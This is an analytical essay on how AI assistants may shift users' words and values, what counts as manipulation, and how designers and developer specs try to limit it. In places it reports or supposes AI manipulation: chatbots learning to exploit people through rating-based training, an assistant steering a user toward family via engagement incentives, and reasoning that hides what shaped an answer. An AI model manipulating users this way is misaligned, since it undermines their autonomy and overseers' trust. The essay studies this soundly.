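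Podcasts can't show where a speaker got a word, so the team also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% noticed anything about its vocabulary. Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that people pick up words from an AI and use them as their own, though the test came only minutes later. People pick up words from one another to a similar extent.

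The podcasts also show that such changes can reverse. After "delve" became known as a sign of AI, its use fell to 15% below the estimate in science podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. OpenAI's later models also use it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed elevated.

### From words to values

Vocabulary can change while values stay the same, as when a scientist has a paper polished for an English-language journal. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" hasn't changed their mind about anything, and even a rise in words for "importance" doesn't show what people consider important. Values can also change without affecting vocabulary; the woman could come to care more about her career and still talk about her father in exactly the same words.

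The speech studies do establish that people pick up words from an assistant without noticing and use them in settings where the assistant is absent. Values might spread the same way, but family, religion and the consequences of acting on them, among other things, make values harder to change than vocabulary. But speakers could drop "delve" because they had learned to recognise it, and an assumption about what grown children owe their parents would be much harder to recognise as an assistant's.

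Liapis and Panagopoulos propose a ladder of evidence from words up to concepts, and they insist on comparing any change with what would have happened without AI. That comparison is difficult for values, which shifted between generations long before AI. Qiu and colleagues suggest making it with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies for a randomly chosen group of users. If researchers ran such a trial for several years, recording people's words and also asking about their values, they could measure the pull that Tomašev and colleagues had to assume.

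## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation, and designing for it

A trial could measure exactly how much an assistant shifts its users' values without showing whether that influence was wrong. Teachers, friends and novels also change what people value, often without their consent. Few adults wish they had avoided all such influence, so not every change in values should count as harm.

Suppose the woman with the job offer has talked with her assistant most evenings since January, and gets the offer in June. By then she cares less about her career and more about her family. She turns the promotion down, moves near her father and is glad she did. Her priorities could have changed in at least two ways. In the invited version, she told the assistant in January that work seemed to be crowding out everything else, and asked it to question her about that. In the uninvited version, she never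 raised the subject. The assistant kept mentioning her father because she talked most about him, and training on users' reactions had taught it to return to whatever kept people talking.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often without their fully realising it.

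The word "deliberately" matters in the uninvited version because nobody set out to change her, and everything the assistant said about her father may have been true and kind. A definition that requires intent would probably not count this as manipulation. It would probably also exclude any system that learned by trial and error to exploit people, as chatbots did when researchers trained them on simulated users' ratings. For AI, it makes more sense to judge manipulation by how the influence works. An assistant manipulates its user if it bypasses or exploits her judgement, whether or not anyone meant it to.

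Researchers who measure manipulation sometimes use a much broader standard. In the instructions that Sharma and colleagues gave their rating model, distorted value judgements include confident moral verdicts that a user adopts uncritically, even if the verdicts are honest. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, deducts five points when an assistant directly presses users to abandon a value they have stated. It deducts three for subtler steering, such as raising counterarguments that the user didn't ask for, which a friend might also do.

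### Five criteria for a change in values

One can also judge the change itself. The table applies five criteria to both versions of the woman's story.

| Criterion | Question | Invited | Uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement beforehand | Did she agree to it in January? | Passes, if agreeing to be questioned is enough | Fails |
| Endorsement afterwards | Is she glad in June? | Passes | Passes |
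| Informed reflection | Would she approve if she knew how it happened? | Probably passes | Unclear |
| Quality of the process | Did she direct the change, and could she have stopped it? | Passes | Mostly fails |
| Unambiguous desirability | Would every version of her prefer the result to having no AI? | Fails | Fails |

Requiring people to endorse an influence beforehand lets their earliest self veto later changes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules her current request, but if it obeys, her first instruction was pointless. People also can't easily approve a new value in advance, because they don't hold it yet. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that they can still work towards a value they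 only dimly grasp, as someone does who takes a music class hoping to come to love the music. People who invite influence on their values are doing something similar.

Endorsement afterwards is the weakest of the five because the influence may have changed the person judging it, as happened to Bob with the conspiracy theories and as happens to contented members of a successful cult.

Asking what people would endorse on informed reflection is meant to fix this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a legitimate change as one that a person would endorse after further deliberation, as opposed to drift caused by pressure or manipulation. If the woman learned why her assistant kept mentioning her father, she could reasonably be furious, or she could reasonably say that it had stumbled on something she needed to hear. But the same paper, criticising economists'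 attempts to correct errors in people's preferences, points out that someone has to decide what counts as full information. In practice, she would probably also ask the assistant to help her reflect.

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, instead judges a change in values by how it came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Her main test of legitimacy is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In her example, one person comes to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity, and another because a cult indoctrinates her. Only the first change is legitimate, although both people end up with the same taste.

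Her harder case is someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it. Nobody coerced this person, but they didn't choose the change either. The uninvited version is similar. The woman could have closed the app on any evening, but she didn't know she was changing, so she had no reason to stop.

The process test has gaps. Most upbringing is legitimate even though children direct very little of it. An adult may sensibly choose a treatment programme because it is hard to leave halfway. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point.

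Unambiguous desirability is the strictest criterion. Carroll and colleagues require that for every cognitive state $\theta$ the person could reach,

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the total score that a person in that state would expect to give, $\pi$ is the AI's behaviour and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Suppose that without AI the woman would have taken the promotion. Her career-minded self scores the promotion 7 and the move 5, and her family-minded self scores them 4 and 9. The move fails because her career-minded self loses two points, even though she invited the questions that led to it.

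The criterion allows some help. For example, the assistant could find a way for her to take the promotion and work from her father's town, provided her two selves scored that option 8 and 7. But the criterion ignores how she changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people can't use these scores to directly express a preference about influence itself, so if she were happy to be swayed by evidence but not by flattery, she would have no way to register that.

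The process test is probably the most useful of the five for designers. They can apply it without first settling what users ought to value, by checking whether users know about an influence and can stop it. Informed reflection then serves as a second check, for influences that users could have stopped but would resent if they understood them.

### Choosing for a self who does not exist yet

All five criteria assume that at least one version of the woman can judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul questions this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Before having a child, she argues, people can't know what it will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about. So they can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which they prefer. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to find out who they would become.

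Looking after a dying parent may be an experience of this kind. An assistant could describe it vividly, but the description would come from what other people have written, and the woman might mistake it for knowledge of how she would feel. In 2019 Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related problem for nudges. Supporters often justify nudges on the grounds that they make people better off by their own judgement. But if people would end up content whichever way someone nudged them, that standard gives no basis for choosing which way to nudge.

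Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks that such decisions can still be rational. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like a group whose members want different things, and takes a weighted average of their scores. With only a present and a later self, this is

$$U = w\,u_{\text{now}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

If the woman takes the promotion and stays career-minded, both selves score it 7, so the average is 7 whatever the weights. If she moves, her present self scores it 5 and her later, family-minded self scores it 9. With equal weights, the options tie. If her present self gets 70% of the weight, moving scores 6.2 and she should take the promotion. If it gets 30%, moving scores 7.8 and she should move. The method makes the disagreement clear, but its recommendation depends on $w$.

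Pettigrew asks how a person should choose for herself. An assistant that maximised the same formula would have an incentive to influence her whenever her later selves had any weight. Giving them no weight would bring back the earliest self's veto. The formula is therefore safer as an aid to her own thinking than as an assistant's objective.

### When sincere endorsement misleads

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has a more basic worry. Dai suspects that human value judgements are sensible only within a fairly small range of situations, just as machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. For example, an image classifier can label ordinary photographs correctly and then mistake a slightly altered one for something absurd.

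AI could take people outside that range without any hostile intent, by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt or by offering temptations stronger than any they have met. When people ask for help working out what they want, an AI that searches for the answer they find most compelling may in effect be searching for flaws in their judgement. It might find a moral argument that is wrong but so persuasive that almost everyone who heard it would sincerely endorse its conclusion.

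Dai also thinks it is easier to manipulate someone's values than to protect them. An AI trying to change a person's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but an AI trying to protect them has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting the person off from all outside arguments would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop them learning.

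One objection is that people can reason explicitly, which has helped them cope with conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai replies that reasoning may eventually reach the right answer but still be wrong for a long time, and that extremist movements have exploited its errors using only human persuaders. Another objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken, because there is no further standard for them to match. But people sometimes look back on things they once valued and conclude, by standards they held all along, that someone fooled them.

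Dai's argument is an analogy, and nobody has shown that AI can produce irresistible moral arguments. The argument most weakens the case for relying on informed reflection, since an assistant that supplied the information could also shape the reflection. It gives some support to relying on gut feelings, because someone whose reasoning has led her to an appalling conclusion may do better to distrust the reasoning. The sensible precaution for the woman is to keep her decision reversible where she can, for example by asking for a year's leave before she resigns.

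### Designs tested on people

Assistants can ask questions instead of giving verdicts, so that the user has to produce her own reasons and can inspect them more easily. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Makransky and colleagues in which a tutoring chatbot prompted students to connect ideas and explain their reasoning. These students did better on assessments than students who had traditional instruction. The experiment shows that a chatbot that asks questions can teach well, but not that asking works better than telling, because it compared the chatbot with ordinary teaching. It also concerned learning, not values. Assistants told to recommend nothing still moved people's priorities towards personal goals, so questions can steer people too. "What would you regret?" and "What do you owe him?" would start the woman on different trains of thought.

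Friction means making the user do some work before accepting an answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forms of friction, such as having participants make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply explained its recommendations, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than those who don't. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose between designs by user ratings would therefore tend to discard the ones that best prevent overreliance.

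Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a more elaborate kind of friction. Several AI agents would argue openly, with one as devil's advocate, and leave the user to decide. The proposal itself hasn't been tested with users. The paper's data come from software that classified 1,223 papers on human–computer interaction, so they reflect researchers' priorities. Of the papers from early 2026, 67.3% favoured removing friction and 13.1% defended users' control over their own reasoning, down from 19.1% in 2025. Xu and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may only appear to debate. If every agent assumed that an adult child's first duty is to herself, they could argue about the woman's salary without questioning that assumption.

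It is also hard to agree on what protects people. An AI that plays devil's advocate is meant to defend the user's judgement, but it could lose points on *HumanAgencyBench* for raising counterarguments the user didn't ask for. Letting users switch this behaviour on would mostly resolve the conflict, though the people who most need it may be the least likely to do so.

People also liked the dashboard that showed a chatbot's guesses about them and the coding assistant that stopped before unpredictable choices, but neither experiment measured whether the tool helped people keep their own values.

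### Proposals that still need such tests

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, want to train the user instead of changing the assistant. They argue that long use can gradually alter what people believe, how sure they need to be and when they act, mostly without their noticing. They suggest habits for four moments:

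1. Before starting, decide whether the AI is serving as a tool, an adviser or something like a friend, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo.
2. During the conversation, ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the answer in another format, and see whether it is still convincing.
3. Over longer use, treat signs of narrowing, such as asking the same question in new words, as a cue to stop or look for alternatives.
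4. Before acting, check with an independent source and, if the stakes are high, wait.

Waiting looks the most promising for the woman. In the experiment with non-directive assistants, the shift in priorities had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, so a delay might let a temporary effect wear off before she replied to her manager. A delay would not undo a change that had built up over six months. The other habits depend on her noticing that something is off, and general warnings about biased suggestions have failed even when people had just read them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present a framework and a research agenda but no evidence that the habits work.

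Alam's PAUSE, a free web questionnaire, serves the same purpose. It covers how a person has used AI over the past two weeks and gives separate scores from 0 to 100 for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. A high score means more reported offloading, not weaker ability. Alam does not claim that the scores are reliable or valid. They also would not reveal a change in values, since someone could write every email herself and still absorb her AI assistant's view of family duty.

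The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* points out manipulative tactics to the user. It can flag a particular sentence, which makes it more specific than a general warning, but it is less suited to exposing influence through omission or repetition. In the uninvited version, for example, no single remark about the woman's father would deserve a label.

Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems represent what people care about with "thick models of value", which record how values support one another and what people mean by them. A ranking of preferences can record that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. It also treats an addiction much like a value. When a user asks about health, for example, an assistant using a thick model might establish that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible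 life.

Suppose the woman's assistant had recorded that she values her career because it makes her independent and pays for her father's care. If she lost interest in the promotion after the care became free, the assistant could recognise that her circumstances had changed but her values hadn't. If she lost interest without such a reason, it could ask her about it. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In a 2024 trial by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, 500 Americans described their values to a chatbot in roughly this form, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. This suggests that chatbots can collect such descriptions well, but it doesn't show that an assistant using them would protect anyone from drift.

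An assistant could also offer several cultural perspectives, for example by explaining how people who see care for parents as a duty would approach the woman's choice, and how people who value independence would. This would at least show that the default answer is one of several. Alam cites a 2026 study by Wan and Kalman, which used diverse AI personas, as part of the evidence that varied output can offset some effects of offloading. But personas are not cultures, and models prompted to imagine a type of person tend to produce a caricature, so the woman might not recognise the people in the assistant's description of her own culture.

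### What developers have written down

Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to change people's beliefs through legitimate means such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant emotional appeals, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who only wants working code.

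The disclosure test suits human manipulators because they know what they are hiding, but a model may have no access to what influenced its answer. If training had made the assistant more likely to mention the woman's father, the model might be unable to detect that, and the test would then miss the influence. Claude's visible reasoning, for instance, almost never mentioned the user's identity, even when that identity affected the answer.

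OpenAI has long prohibited steering; under its *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant must not pursue an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update adds defaults on supporting agency and following relevant social norms, and describes how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants.

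These aims can conflict. An assistant that relied on its memories from January would treat the woman as ambitious in June. One that followed the norms around her might remind her what daughters are supposed to do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

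There is little evidence of how well models follow such principles. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *HumanAgencyBench* found low to moderate support for agency in 2025 assistants. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. They may have scored worst there because they voiced moral concerns more readily, which the scoring penalises, so a different definition of manipulation might have changed the ranking. Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their ratings can't show how well later models follow it.

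A better test would use decisions like the woman's. *CogManip* (2026) includes a "life planning" scenario in which users ask for the pros and cons of a long-term choice. It assesses how objective the assistant is and how far it intervenes. But whoever scores the answers needs some idea of what a balanced list looks like. The woman and the assistant might disagree about that, for example about whether her father's loneliness belongs near the top.

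### Who decides which influence is healthy

A designer who tries to prevent unhealthy influence needs a view of what healthy influence is, and can impose that view on every user. The process test, for example, treats a change as more legitimate the more the individual directed it. That will appeal to people who think adults should work out their values for themselves, but someone who believes that values properly come from parents, elders or scripture may see the woman's private evenings of self-questioning as the unhealthy part. Xiao Ge and colleagues' survey also suggested that people from different cultures want different amounts of influence from an AI, so an assistant designed to minimise its influence would suit some users better than others.

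Developers try to avoid this charge. Anthropic says that by good values it doesn't mean a fixed set of correct ones, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want to adjudicate morality very broadly. Edelman and colleagues compare thick models of value to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say. The comparison is limited because their models are also supposed to separate real values, such as love and responsibility, from fads, addictions and the effects of social pressure. Someone has to decide whether the woman's ambition is a real value or one of the others, and that decision could determine the advice she gets.

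Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which interact with people will change people's preferences whether or not designers plan for it, so a designer who ignores the problem leaves the direction of that change to training and commercial incentives. A fairer complaint is that outsiders often can't see the choices designers make. The legal scholar Yuval Shany makes this complaint about Anthropic's constitution in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He objects that the constitution gives little detail about how it is used in training, and leaves unclear where the company's more specific guidelines come from and which take priority.

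Publishing those choices would let people dispute them, and giving users some control would let them change the default. The woman could tell her assistant how much to challenge her, whether to bring up her family unasked and whose traditions to take seriously. The assistant would still face Alice's problem. If the woman asked in January for hard questions about her career and in June for them to stop, it would have to decide whether she had changed her mind or was avoiding the questions she had wanted it to ask.
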